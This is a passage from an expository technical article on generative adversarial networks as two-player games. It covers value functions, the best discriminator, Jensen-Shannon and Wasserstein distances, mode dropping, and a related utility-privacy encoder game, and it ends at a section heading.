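# Generative adversarial networks as two-player games, and how they differ from training for utility and privacy

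## Losses, opponents and equilibria: the background

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, usually images. The discriminator estimates whether a sample came from a collection of real data or from the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and proved that under ideal conditions the contest has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data. Researchers have since used a learned opponent to train encoders, networks that turn a record into a new representation, so that the representation stays useful for one prediction while hiding a private fact about the person it describes. In both cases, at least part of the measure of error is itself a network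 that changes during training.

### Networks, losses and gradient steps

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters. It passes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photo, through layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The weights and constants are the parameters. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, gives the example of a network that outputs 1 if a photo contains a cat and 0 if it does not. Even a network with one layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function, though it may need an impractically large number of units.

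Training means finding good values for a network's parameters. A loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A gradient step moves every parameter slightly against its slope, and the learning rate sets how far. Gradient descent repeats this step many times. The goal is a low average loss on fresh examples from the same source, and the loss on the training examples stands in for it. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) calls the training loss the empirical risk and the average loss on fresh examples the population risk.

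The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.105 for a probability of 0.9, 0.693 for 0.5 and 2.303 for 0.1. A classifier with one input x and one weight w shows how a gradient step works. Its output p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) is the probability that a photo shows a cat. Suppose a photo of a cat gives x = 2, and w starts at 0. Then p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The slope of the loss with respect to w is (p − 1)x = −1, so a step with learning rate 0.5 raises w to 0.5. Now p is 0.73 and the loss is 0.313. A second step raises w to 0.77 and p to 0.82, and lowers the loss to 0.195.

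### A distribution over images

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. A die has six outcomes. A picture on a grid of 28 by 28 dots, each either black or white, has 2^784, or about 10^236, and nearly all of them look like static. The distribution of handwritten digits puts almost all of its probability on the tiny share that look like digits, and more on common ways of writing a 7 than on rare ones. Nobody can write this distribution down, but people have samples from it. Learning the distribution means using those samples to build a model whose own distribution is close to it.

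Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2016) distinguishes generative models that can compute the probability of any given image from those that only produce samples. Models of the first kind can be trained by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed samples most probable. *Notes on Kernel Methods* (Pérez-Rosero, Salazar-Dubois and colleagues, 2025) shows, for example, that the maximum-likelihood estimate of the centre of a bell curve of known width is the average of the data. The generator of a GAN, G, only produces samples. It turns random noise n, drawn from a simple distribution, into an image G(n). These images follow a distribution p_g, but training doesn't require a formula for it.

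Unlike a photo given to a cat classifier, a particular draw of noise has no correct answer to compare the output with. According to Zhao, a generator does well when its outputs as a whole have the right statistics, whether or not any one of them matches a training image. Training against a fixed target anyway can produce blurry images. Goodfellow reproduces an experiment by Lotter and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the next frame in a video of a moving head. Several next frames were possible, so with mean squared error as the loss (the average squared difference between predicted and actual pixels), the network did best by averaging them. As a result, the ears practically vanished and the eyes blurred. When the researchers added a GAN loss, the predicted frame came out sharp.

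### Measuring uncertainty and difference

Four quantities recur in the theory of both games. The first, entropy, measures how uncertain an outcome is:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

The sum runs over all outcomes x. A fair die has entropy ln 6 (about 1.79), a loaded die has less, and an outcome that is certain has none.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a distribution Q serves as a model of a distribution P:

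KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. It equals the cross-entropy, −Σ P(x) ln Q(x), minus the entropy of P. If P is the data and Q the model, the entropy of P does not depend on the model's parameters, so lowering the cross-entropy is the same as lowering the KL divergence, as Hohm points out. The order of the two distributions matters, which is why *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) says the KL divergence is not strictly a distance. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, KL(P‖Q) is 0.51 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.37. If Q gives zero probability to an outcome that P can produce, KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

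The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both awkward features by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two coins is 0.10 in either order. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and it reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when P and Q have no outcomes in common.

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a private attribute S and a representation Z it is

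I(S;Z) = H(S) + H(Z) − H(S,Z)

where H(S,Z) is the entropy of the pair. It is zero exactly when S and Z are independent. Suppose S is a yes-or-no attribute, evenly split in the population, and Z is a single yes or no that agrees with S 80% of the time. Then I(S;Z) is 0.19, out of a possible 0.69, and someone who guesses S from Z is right 80% of the time. Leakage, the information about S that an attacker can recover from Z, is reported in either currency, as mutual information or as an attacker's accuracy.

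JSD is also a mutual information. If a fair coin flip decides whether a sample is drawn from P or from Q, JSD(P, Q) is the information that the sample gives about the flip. A discriminator that separates real images from generated ones and an adversary that infers a private attribute therefore face the same kind of problem, guessing a hidden label from an observation.

### Games, best responses and equilibria

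In mathematics, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A game is zero-sum if the payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Nachbar (2023), in *Game Theory Basics I*, opens with rock-paper-scissors. The table gives the payoff to one player, Ann. The other player, Ben, gets the same number with the opposite sign.

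| | Ben: rock | Ben: paper | Ben: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Ann: paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ann: scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given opponent's strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response to rock. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

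Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in fixed moves, which game theorists call pure strategies. For each of the nine possible pairs of moves, the losing player, or either player in a tie, could gain by switching to the move that beats the opponent's. Players who took turns making best responses would therefore cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever.

Once the players can randomise, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which each plays every move a third of the time. When Ben does this, all three of Ann's moves earn 0 on average, so she cannot gain by changing her strategy, and the same is true for Ben when Ann does it. If Ben uses any other mixture, Ann can exploit it. For example, if he plays rock one time in six, paper one time in three and scissors half the time, she earns 1/6 a round on average by always playing rock.

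Randomising also removes the disadvantage of moving first. If Ann had to announce a fixed move, Ben would beat it and she would get −1, while if Ben had to announce his, she would get +1. If they can announce a mixture instead, she gets 0 in both cases, which is the value of the game. Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies: maximising one's worst case and minimising the opponent's best case lead to the same value. The order matters a good deal for a GAN, whose objective is a minimum over one network of a maximum over the other.

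Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. His theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because a weight can be any real number, which makes the set of strategies infinite. A game with infinitely many strategies may have no equilibrium. In Nachbar's example, you name a number below 1 and receive a billion dollars with that probability. Whatever you name, a slightly larger number would have been better, so you have no best response and the game has no equilibrium. Similarly, no value of w is best for the one-weight cat classifier, because its loss on that photo keeps falling as w grows and never reaches zero.

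### Three training set-ups

"Adversarial training" can also mean training a classifier on deliberately perturbed inputs, which is a different subject. The opponents discussed here are learned networks, and their effect is easiest to see by first considering training without one.

Training one network to predict both smiling and age from face photos is an ordinary optimisation problem. The training loss is the sum of the two prediction losses, perhaps with a weight on one of them, and each is a fixed function of the network's own parameters. The two goals may conflict, but every gradient step lowers the same total, and the solution is a minimum, a point where no small change to the parameters reduces that total.

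A GAN trains two networks, a generator G and a discriminator D. D is a classifier much like the cat classifier, but with the labels "data" and "generated", and its loss is the standard cross-entropy. D's updates lower this loss and G's updates raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare G to counterfeiters and D to the police. Goodfellow describes GAN training as a game because each network's loss depends on the other's parameters, which it cannot adjust. The solution is an equilibrium, and D's next step may undo an improvement for G.

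The utility and privacy game combines a fixed task loss with a loss that two players push in opposite directions. An encoder E turns each photo X into a representation Z, which its owner releases or uses. A task head T predicts the wanted label Y from Z, such as whether the person is smiling, and an adversary A predicts the private attribute S, such as the person's sex. E and T both lower the task loss, so they count as one player. A lowers its own cross-entropy on S while E raises it, and a weight α sets how much hiding S matters relative to predicting Y.

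The contest keeps its zero-sum character despite the fixed loss. Nachbar notes that a player's best responses stay the same if one adds to that player's payoffs an amount that depends only on what the opponents do. A has no influence over the task loss, so adding it to A's payoffs leaves A's best responses unchanged. The two players' payoffs then cancel exactly, and the result is a two-player zero-sum game, as in the original GAN.

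The main difference is what the opponent measures. D compares generated images with real ones, so G has a target outside the game, the data distribution, and nobody has to choose how closely G should match it. A makes no such comparison. A representation that is the same for every photo defeats A completely, and only the task loss discourages it. A person therefore has to choose α, and the solution depends on that choice.

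## The GAN game and why its solution is the data distribution

### The value function

One number describes the whole contest between G and D. Goodfellow and colleagues call it the value function:

V(D, G) = Mean_x[ln D(x)] + Mean_n[ln(1 − D(G(n)))]

Mean_x is an average over images x from the data, and Mean_n is an average over draws of the noise n. D(x) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the label "data". D's updates raise V and G's updates lower it, so training looks for

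min over G of max over D of V(D, G)

When real and generated images come in equal numbers, V equals −2 times the average cross-entropy loss of the discriminator D. If D outputs 0.9 on every real image and 0.1 on every generated one, V = 2 ln 0.9 ≈ −0.211. If D outputs 0.5 on everything, V = 2 ln 0.5 = −ln 4 ≈ −1.386. If D is always right and certain, V reaches its maximum of 0. Since D can output 0.5 whatever the generator G does, the best discriminator's V is never below −ln 4, and the most G can do is reduce it to that value.

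Only the second average depends on G. Real images never enter G's loss, so everything G learns about the data comes through D, as Goodfellow notes in his 2016 tutorial.

### The training algorithm

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw m noise vectors and pass them through G to get m generated images.
2. Draw m real images from the training set.
3. Compute V on these 2m images and move D's parameters one step up its gradient.
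4. Do steps 1 to 3 k times in total.
5. Draw m new noise vectors and move G's parameters one step down the gradient of the average of ln(1 − D(G(n))).

D's parameters stay fixed during step 5. The slope of D's output with respect to each pixel of a generated image shows which changes to the image would raise the probability that D gives to "data". Multiplying these slopes by the slopes of the pixels with respect to G's parameters and summing the products gives the gradient for G. This works only if a small change in G's parameters makes a small change in its output, which is why the basic method suits images better than words.

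D trains for only k steps per round because training it to its optimum each time would take too much computation and, on a finite training set, cause overfitting. A few steps per round keep D near its optimum as long as G changes slowly. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, which takes the least computation, and the 2016 tutorial also recommended one step for each player.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested GANs on handwritten digits, faces and small colour photos. To score the digits and faces, they fitted a smooth density to the generated samples and measured the log-likelihood it gave to held-out images. The GAN scored 225 on the digits, against 214 for the best of three earlier models, and 2,057 on the faces, against 2,110 for the best earlier model. They warned that this method has high variance and works poorly in many dimensions, so the scores are weak evidence that the GAN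 had learned the data distribution, and their mathematical argument was stronger.

### The best discriminator

The proof begins with D's best response to a fixed generator. Averaging over the noise is the same as averaging over the images that G makes from it, so V is a sum over all possible images:

V(D, G) = Σ [p_data(x) ln D(x) + p_g(x) ln(1 − D(x))]

For images with continuous pixel values the sum becomes an integral. Suppose D can take any value at any image, independently of its values elsewhere. Then each term of the sum has its own maximum, and finding it is a problem in one variable. Write a for p_data(x), b for p_g(x) and y for D(x). The slope of a ln y + b ln(1 − y) is a/y − b/(1 − y), which is positive when y is small, zero at y = a/(a + b) and negative beyond. The best discriminator is therefore

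D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If an image is three times as common in the data as in G's samples, D* outputs 0.75, the probability that the image is real when half the images D sees are real.

A classifier can learn to approximate D* from labelled samples, without a formula for p_data or p_g. The ratio D/(1 − D) then estimates p_data/p_g, and Goodfellow considers this estimate the key approximation that sets GANs apart from other generative models. Biau, Sangnier and colleagues (2018) proved in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* that D* is the only maximiser when p_g is positive everywhere. D's output has no effect on V at images that neither distribution produces.

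### From the best discriminator to the Jensen-Shannon divergence

The next step is to put D* back into V. The result, C(G), is the value that G faces against the best possible opponent:

C(G) = Σ p_data(x) ln [p_data(x)/(p_data(x) + p_g(x))] + Σ p_g(x) ln [p_g(x)/(p_data(x) + p_g(x))]

Both denominators are 2M(x), where M is again the average of the two distributions, and taking the factor 2 out of each logarithm subtracts ln 2. The probabilities in each distribution add up to 1, so the two subtractions come to −ln 4 in total. The remaining terms are Kullback-Leibler divergences:

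C(G) = −ln 4 + KL(p_data‖M) + KL(p_g‖M) = −ln 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_g)

The JSD is zero only when two distributions are equal, so C(G) reaches its minimum, −ln 4, only when p_g = p_data. D* then outputs 0.5 for every image.

Dividing the game's value at the best discriminator by −2 gives that discriminator's average cross-entropy, ln 2 − JSD. A discriminator that always outputs 1/2 has a cross-entropy of ln 2, so the JSD is how much the best discriminator reduces cross-entropy compared with guessing.

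The original proof assumes that both distributions have densities. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (Sinn and Rawat, 2017) gives a more general version that also covers discrete outcomes, such as coin flips.

### A worked example with two outcomes

Let the data be a fair coin, so p_data = (0.5, 0.5) for heads and tails, and let the generator produce heads 90% of the time, so p_g = (0.9, 0.1). The best discriminator outputs 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.357 for heads and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.833 for tails. The value is

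V = 0.5 ln 0.357 + 0.5 ln 0.833 + 0.9 ln 0.643 + 0.1 ln 0.167 = −1.183

That is about 0.203 above the floor of −1.386, and half of this gap is the JSD, 0.102 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The table shows the same calculation for generators further from and closer to the data.

| p_g (heads, tails) | D* for heads | D* for tails | V | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
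| (1, 0) | 0.333 | 1 | −0.955 | 0.216 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.357 | 0.833 | −1.183 | 0.102 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.417 | 0.625 | −1.344 | 0.021 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.386 | 0 |

If the data are fair coin flips, a generator that never produces tails has a JSD of only 0.216 nats from the data, whereas KL(p_data‖p_g) is infinite. The original GAN objective therefore limits the penalty for leaving out part of the data.

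D's outputs also show which way p_g should move. When p_g is (0.9, 0.1), each unit of probability on heads contributes ln 0.643 = −0.442 to V, and each unit on tails contributes ln 0.167 = −1.792. Moving probability from heads to tails therefore lowers V at a rate of 1.350 per unit. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers the probability of heads from 0.9 to 0.765. D* changes in response, this rate drops to 0.637, and the next step lowers the probability of heads to 0.701. The rate keeps shrinking and reaches zero when the probability of heads is 0.5.

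### The convergence proof and its premises

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in general, under three premises:

- G and D have unlimited capacity, so they can represent any distribution and any function.
- D reaches its optimum for the current G in every round.
- Each update changes p_g itself, by a small amount, in the direction that lowers C(G).

Under these conditions p_g converges to p_data.

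The proof uses the fact that C(G) is convex. For a fixed D, each p_g(x) in the sum for V has a constant multiplier, so V is a straight-line function of p_g. Each possible D gives one such line, and C(G) is the highest of them at each point. The maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex, or bowl-shaped, so C(G) has no false minima. Its slope at any point is the slope of the highest line there, which belongs to D*. Going downhill on V with D* held fixed is therefore the same as going downhill on C(G), and small enough steps lead to the minimum, where p_g = p_data.

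None of the premises holds for real networks. A generator of a given size can produce only a limited family of distributions, and Biau and colleagues dismiss the case where this family includes the data distribution as of no practical interest, because real data are too complex. The target then becomes the member of the family with the lowest JSD from the data. They proved that there is exactly one such member if, among other conditions, the family is convex, meaning that a mixture of any two members is also a member. Even a family as simple as the bell curves isn't convex, because an equal mixture of two that lie far apart has two humps. The discriminator is also limited, which changes what it can detect.

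D does not reach its optimum either. With k = 1, it takes one step per round on a small sample of images. Even a perfectly optimised D would be optimal only for the finite samples, and Sinn and Rawat showed that p_g = p_data is then no longer guaranteed.

The third premise fails because training adjusts G's parameters, and p_g changes only as a consequence. The coin shows how this destroys convexity. Suppose a single weight w sets the probability of heads to 1/(1 + e^(−w)). C(G) is convex as a function of the probability, but as a function of w it flattens out as w grows, approaching −0.955 from below. At w = 2.2 the probability of heads is 0.9 and the slope with respect to w is 0.12. At w = 5 the probability is 0.993, a worse generator, but the slope is only 0.026. This curve still has a single minimum, but a network with many layers can have others. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged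 this and justified using such networks by how well they perform in practice. According to the survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), V is neither convex in G's parameters nor concave in D's, so the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold.

### A stronger gradient for the generator

Early in training, G's images look nothing like the data, so D(G(n)) is close to 0. There, ln(1 − D(G(n))) is nearly flat in s, the score that D's last layer computes. D's output is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the slope of ln(1 − D) with respect to s is −D. If D gives a generated image a probability of 0.01 of being real, G receives a signal of size 0.01, although such images most need to change.

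In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained G to raise ln D(G(n)) instead of lowering ln(1 − D(G(n))). Researchers call this goal the non-saturating loss. The slope of ln D with respect to s is 1 − D, which is largest when D is most confident that the image is generated.

| D(G(n)) | Signal from the original loss | Signal from the non-saturating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
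| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

*Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) shows that, for any one image, the two losses push s in the same direction and differ only in strength. But the losses weight images differently, so their averages over a batch can move G in different directions.

The game is also no longer zero-sum. In the original game, D's payoff is V and G's is −V. The non-saturating loss leaves D's payoff at V but changes G's to the average of ln D(G(n)), so no single value function describes the game. For example, if D's output on a generated image rises from 0.01 to 0.5, D's payoff for that image falls by 0.68, from −0.01 to −0.69, while G's rises by 3.91, from −4.61 to −0.69. The solution is still p_g = p_data, because the best discriminator there outputs 0.5 everywhere and so has no slope for G to follow.

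Away from the solution, G is no longer minimising the JSD. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that with D* held fixed, the gradient of the non-saturating loss is the gradient of

KL(p_g‖p_data) − 2 JSD(p_data, p_g)

The coin example supports this theorem, although *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017) questions it. When the probability of heads is 0.9, the slope of the KL term is ln 9 = 2.197 and the slope of twice the JSD is 1.350, a difference of 0.847. Calculating the slope directly from the discriminator's outputs gives the same value, −ln 0.357 + ln 0.833 = 0.847.

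The minus sign is odd, since that term pushes the two distributions apart. The KL term heavily penalises images that the data would never contain, but only lightly penalises leaving out parts of the data. Arjovsky and Bottou used this to explain why GANs make convincing images but drop modes, meaning whole kinds of data. Goodfellow disagrees. He points out that GANs trained to minimise KL(p_data‖p_g), which heavily penalises omissions, also make sharp images of only a few kinds. He adds that KL(p_g‖p_data) favours covering as many modes as the model can represent, while actual GANs often cover fewer. He therefore blames the training procedure, and his argument that the divergence is not the main cause is the stronger one.

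The stronger gradient can also be noisy enough to make G worse. Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze G, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes separated real from generated images perfectly within 50 steps. Under the original loss, G's gradient shrank quickly as this discriminator trained, in one case by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 steps. Under the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew and became noisier, and updates based on it made the images visibly worse. They also proved that the non-saturating updates have infinite variance if the errors in D and in its slopes are independent random noise. They concede that independence is too strong an assumption, so the experiment is better evidence than the proof.

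### Who moves first

The convergence proof updates p_g in small steps and re-optimizes D after each one. If the generator instead makes its full best response to a fixed discriminator, the resulting p_g is quite different.

If D is frozen at its best response to the generator that produces heads 90% of the time, which is 0.357 for heads and 0.833 for tails, G minimizes V by producing tails every time. V then falls to −2.398, below the floor of −1.386, because that floor applies only when D is optimal for the current G. Once D is optimized again, V rises to −0.955, and G is further from the data than it was before it switched to tails.

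For any fixed discriminator D, V is linear in p_g, so it is lowest when all the probability sits on the image that D rates most likely to be real. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, conclude that each generator update in ordinary training is a partial collapse towards a single point. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned against training G too long without updating D, since G may then turn many different noise vectors into the same image, which they called "the Helvetica scenario".

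In the ideal game, the order of moves does not affect the value. If D has to commit first, its safest choice is to output 0.5 everywhere, and V is −1.386, the same as when G commits first. But the order does affect which generators are optimal. Against a discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere, every generator gets the same V, including one that always produces the same image. The data distribution is the unique solution only when G moves first and D responds. Goodfellow notes that taking gradient steps for both players does not clearly favour either order. Researchers hope it will behave like min max (G first), but it often behaves like max min (D first). For real networks, the two values are not even guaranteed to be equal.

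Metz and colleagues tested whether G does better if its gradient takes D's response into account. Their method, unrolling, computes the next few updates D would make and differentiates through them. This adds a term to G's gradient for how D's reaction to a change in G would alter V. Giving D more steps between G's steps does not add that term, because each network's gradient is still computed with the other network held fixed.

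In a test with eight clusters of points arranged in a circle, an ordinary GAN put nearly all its samples on one cluster at a time and moved from one to the next. With ten unrolled steps, the generator covered all eight. A harder test used stacks of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. When D was a quarter of the size of G, the ordinary GAN produced 31 of the combinations on average, and ten unrolled steps raised this to 327. When D was half the size of G, the average rose from 628 to 817. Anticipating the opponent's response helped, but the generator still missed many combinations, especially when D was small.

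### Other losses and other divergences

The ratio p_data/p_g at every image can be computed from the best discriminator's output, and the JSD is one of many divergences that depend on this ratio. Changing G's loss can make training follow a different divergence. For example, Goodfellow shows that if G's updates raise the average of D/(1 − D) on generated images, then with the best discriminator they follow the gradient of KL(p_data‖p_g), so G does maximum-likelihood learning without computing a likelihood. However, a few images with very high ratios dominate the gradient and make it noisy. A broader method called f-GAN covers many other divergences of this type.

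| Quantity that G's updates lower | What it amounts to, with the best opponent |
|---|---|
| ln(1 − D(G(n))) | 2 JSD(p_data, p_g) |
| −ln D(G(n)) | KL(p_g‖p_data) − 2 JSD(p_data, p_g) |
| −D(G(n))/(1 − D(G(n))) | KL(p_data‖p_g) |
| −f(G(n)), where f is a critic of limited steepness | Wasserstein distance |

The first three rows share a weakness, which *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates with two parallel line segments. The data are spread evenly along a vertical segment, and the generator produces points along an identical segment a distance θ to the side. Unless θ is zero, the distributions have no points in common, so the JSD is ln 2 and both KL divergences are infinite, whether θ is 0.001 or 1,000. The gradient of the JSD is zero whenever θ is not zero, so it cannot guide G to the solution. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities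 that two distributions give to the same event, has the same problem. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that for two distributions concentrated on single points, it is 1 unless the points coincide.

Real GANs are likely to run into this problem. If the noise has fewer numbers than the image has pixels, the generated images lie on a thin surface in the space of possible images, and real images also appear to lie near such a surface. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that two such surfaces almost always overlap in a negligible set or not at all, just as two curves on a page usually cross only at isolated points. The JSD is then at its maximum, however close the surfaces are. This explains why a new discriminator could tell real images from generated ones perfectly, even when the generated ones looked good.

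The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are even when they do not overlap. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. For the parallel lines it is |θ|, which falls steadily as the generator approaches the data. For the coins, with heads at position 0 and tails at position 1, it is 0.4, because 0.4 of the probability has to move one unit.

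Finding the cheapest way to move the earth is impractical for images, but a theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein gives an equivalent formula that looks like a GAN:

W(p_data, p_g) = max over f of ( Mean_x[f(x)] − Mean_n[f(G(n))] )

Here f is any function whose output changes by at most one unit for each unit of distance between inputs. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) gives a simple example in which all the data lie at 0 and all the generated samples lie at 10. The limit on steepness means that f(0) − f(10) can be at most 10, and f(x) = −x reaches 10, so the distance is 10. Without the limit on steepness, f could be scaled up indefinitely and the maximum would be infinite.

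A Wasserstein GAN replaces D with a network that serves as f. Researchers call this network a critic because it outputs a score that can be any number, rather than a probability. The critic's updates raise the difference between the two averages, and G's updates lower it. The Wasserstein distance is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the ideal solution is again p_g = p_data.

A better critic now gives G a more useful gradient, whereas a near-perfect discriminator in the original game gives it almost none. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore trained the critic for five steps for each step of G. To limit the critic's steepness, they clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. They also argued that training the critic to its optimum makes it impossible for the generator to collapse onto a few modes. Zhao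 is more cautious, writing that the Wasserstein loss removes the flat region between distributions that do not overlap, but that the problem is still not convex, modes can still collapse, and nothing guarantees that a network has found the best f.

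## What the generator learns from a limited discriminator and finite data

In practice, a generator wins when the discriminator does no better than guessing. The proof that p_g then equals p_data does not cover a discriminator of fixed size that learns from finite samples. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) showed in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that winning under these conditions guarantees a weaker kind of closeness between p_g and p_data than a small JSD or Wasserstein distance, and that a generator can win while leaving out almost all of the variety in the data.

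### What it means for a GAN to generalise

A classifier generalises if its loss on the training examples is close to its loss on fresh ones. Arora and colleagues carried this idea over to GANs. Training compares a sample of real images with a sample of generated ones, but the goal concerns the two distributions behind the samples. For a chosen measure of distance d, a generator generalises with error ε if, with high probability,

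|d(p_data, p_g) − d(real sample, generated sample)| ≤ ε

The generated sample must be small enough for a practical algorithm to draw. The definition requires the measured distance to be close to the true distance, but neither has to be small. A generator that produces static therefore generalises if both distances are equally large.

Both the JSD and the Wasserstein distance can be badly misleading with finite data, because they can be large even between a distribution and a sample drawn from it. Arora and colleagues give the example of a normal distribution in d dimensions whose coordinates are independent with variance 1/d, so a typical draw lies about one unit from the centre. For m points drawn from this distribution, the JSD between the points and the distribution is ln 2, its maximum, for any finite m. The Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1 unless m grows exponentially with d.

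The JSD result holds because a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any finite set of points, so the two distributions don't overlap. The Wasserstein result depends on how far apart random points are in many dimensions. Two independent draws differ by a little in each coordinate, and the squared differences add up to about 2, so the points are typically 1.41 apart. With 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a small image of a digit, the chance that a fresh draw lies within 1.2 of a given sample point is below one in 100 million. Even with a million sample points, more than 99% of fresh draws are at least 1.2 from all of them. Turning one distribution into the other therefore means moving nearly all the probability mass at least that far.

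The same happens with two separate samples from one distribution. If G reproduces the data distribution exactly, the true distance is zero, but a real sample and a generated sample still have a JSD of ln 2 and a Wasserstein distance of at least 1.1. If G outputs only copies of the training images, the measured Wasserstein distance is close to zero, even though the true one exceeds 1. Training on the measured Wasserstein distance would therefore favor the copying generator over the perfect one. Even with a little noise added to every point, the JSD stays above ln 2 − 1/m.

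### The neural net distance

Real GANs avoid this paradox because their discriminators are much weaker than the ideal ones. Arora and colleagues therefore defined a distance that depends on the discriminators in use. The neural net distance is the largest difference that any discriminator with p parameters can find between its average outputs on two distributions:

d_NN(P, Q) = max over D of |Mean_P[D(x)] − Mean_Q[D(x)]|

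One way to measure the distance between the real and generated distributions is to take the largest difference a discriminator D can produce between its average outputs on the two. If D could be any function with outputs between 0 and 1, this distance would be the total variation. Restricting D to functions of limited steepness gives a version of the Wasserstein distance. In practice, a Wasserstein GAN minimises the distance given by a neural network D, and a variant with logarithms covers the original GAN loss.

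The functions D can compute determine which differences between the data and the generated samples it can detect. Suppose half the data lie at −1 and half at +1, while G always outputs 0. If D must be a straight-line function of x, its average is the same for the data and the generated samples, so the distance is zero. If D can compute max(0, x), its average is 0.5 on the data and 0 on the generated samples, so it detects the difference.

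The neural net distance generalises. Arora and colleagues proved that the measured distance is within ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p), if each sample has at least this many images:

m ≥ c p Δ² ln(L L_φ p/ε) / ε²

Here c is a constant and φ is the function that the loss applies to D's output, such as the logarithm. Δ limits the size of φ, L_φ limits its steepness, and L limits how fast D's output changes with its parameters. Doubling p slightly more than doubles the number of images needed, and halving ε slightly more than quadruples it. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula.

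For a single fixed discriminator, the proof is simple because the chance of a large error in a sample average shrinks exponentially with m. But training picks the discriminator after looking at the sample, so the averages must be accurate for every possible discriminator at once. There are infinitely many, but two discriminators with nearly equal parameters have nearly equal outputs, so checking a finite grid of them is enough. The logarithm of the number of grid points is roughly p ln(L L_φ p/ε), and m must grow in proportion to it to make a large error unlikely at any grid point.

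The guarantee also holds when a long training run reuses the same real images, as long as the logarithm of the number of rounds is at most p. It doesn't depend on the size of G.

### How a generator with few images can win

The same theorem implies that the discriminator can barely distinguish the data from a generator that outputs only the images in a large enough sample, because the sample itself is almost indistinguishable from the distribution it came from. Arora and colleagues concluded that a discriminator with p parameters cannot reliably distinguish the data from a generator whose support, the set of different images it can produce, contains roughly p ln p/ε² images.

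This is severe mode dropping. If faces varied in only 50 independent yes-or-no ways, such as glasses or no glasses, there would be about 10^15 combinations, and a generator with a billion different outputs would cover less than one in a million of them. More training images would not help the discriminator, because it is limited by its size. The generator need not copy the training set, since any other sample of the same size from the data distribution would fool the discriminator as well.

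Some researchers hoped to prevent this by adding an encoder to the GAN. In two such designs, BiGAN and ALI, the encoder maps each image to a noise vector that could have produced it, and the discriminator judges pairs of images and noise vectors. *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) showed that this objective does not rule out mode dropping either. The proof assumes that some pixels of each real image contain random noise. The encoder outputs the noise from these pixels, and the generator uses its noise vector to choose from a limited set of memorised images. The objective is then close to its optimum, although the encoder's output contains nothing meaningful about the images.

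These proofs show that bad solutions exist, but only experiments can show whether training reaches them. Arora and colleagues also proved that the game has an approximate equilibrium if the generator is large enough, but this doesn't show which solution training reaches.

### Strong enough to distinguish, weak enough to generalise

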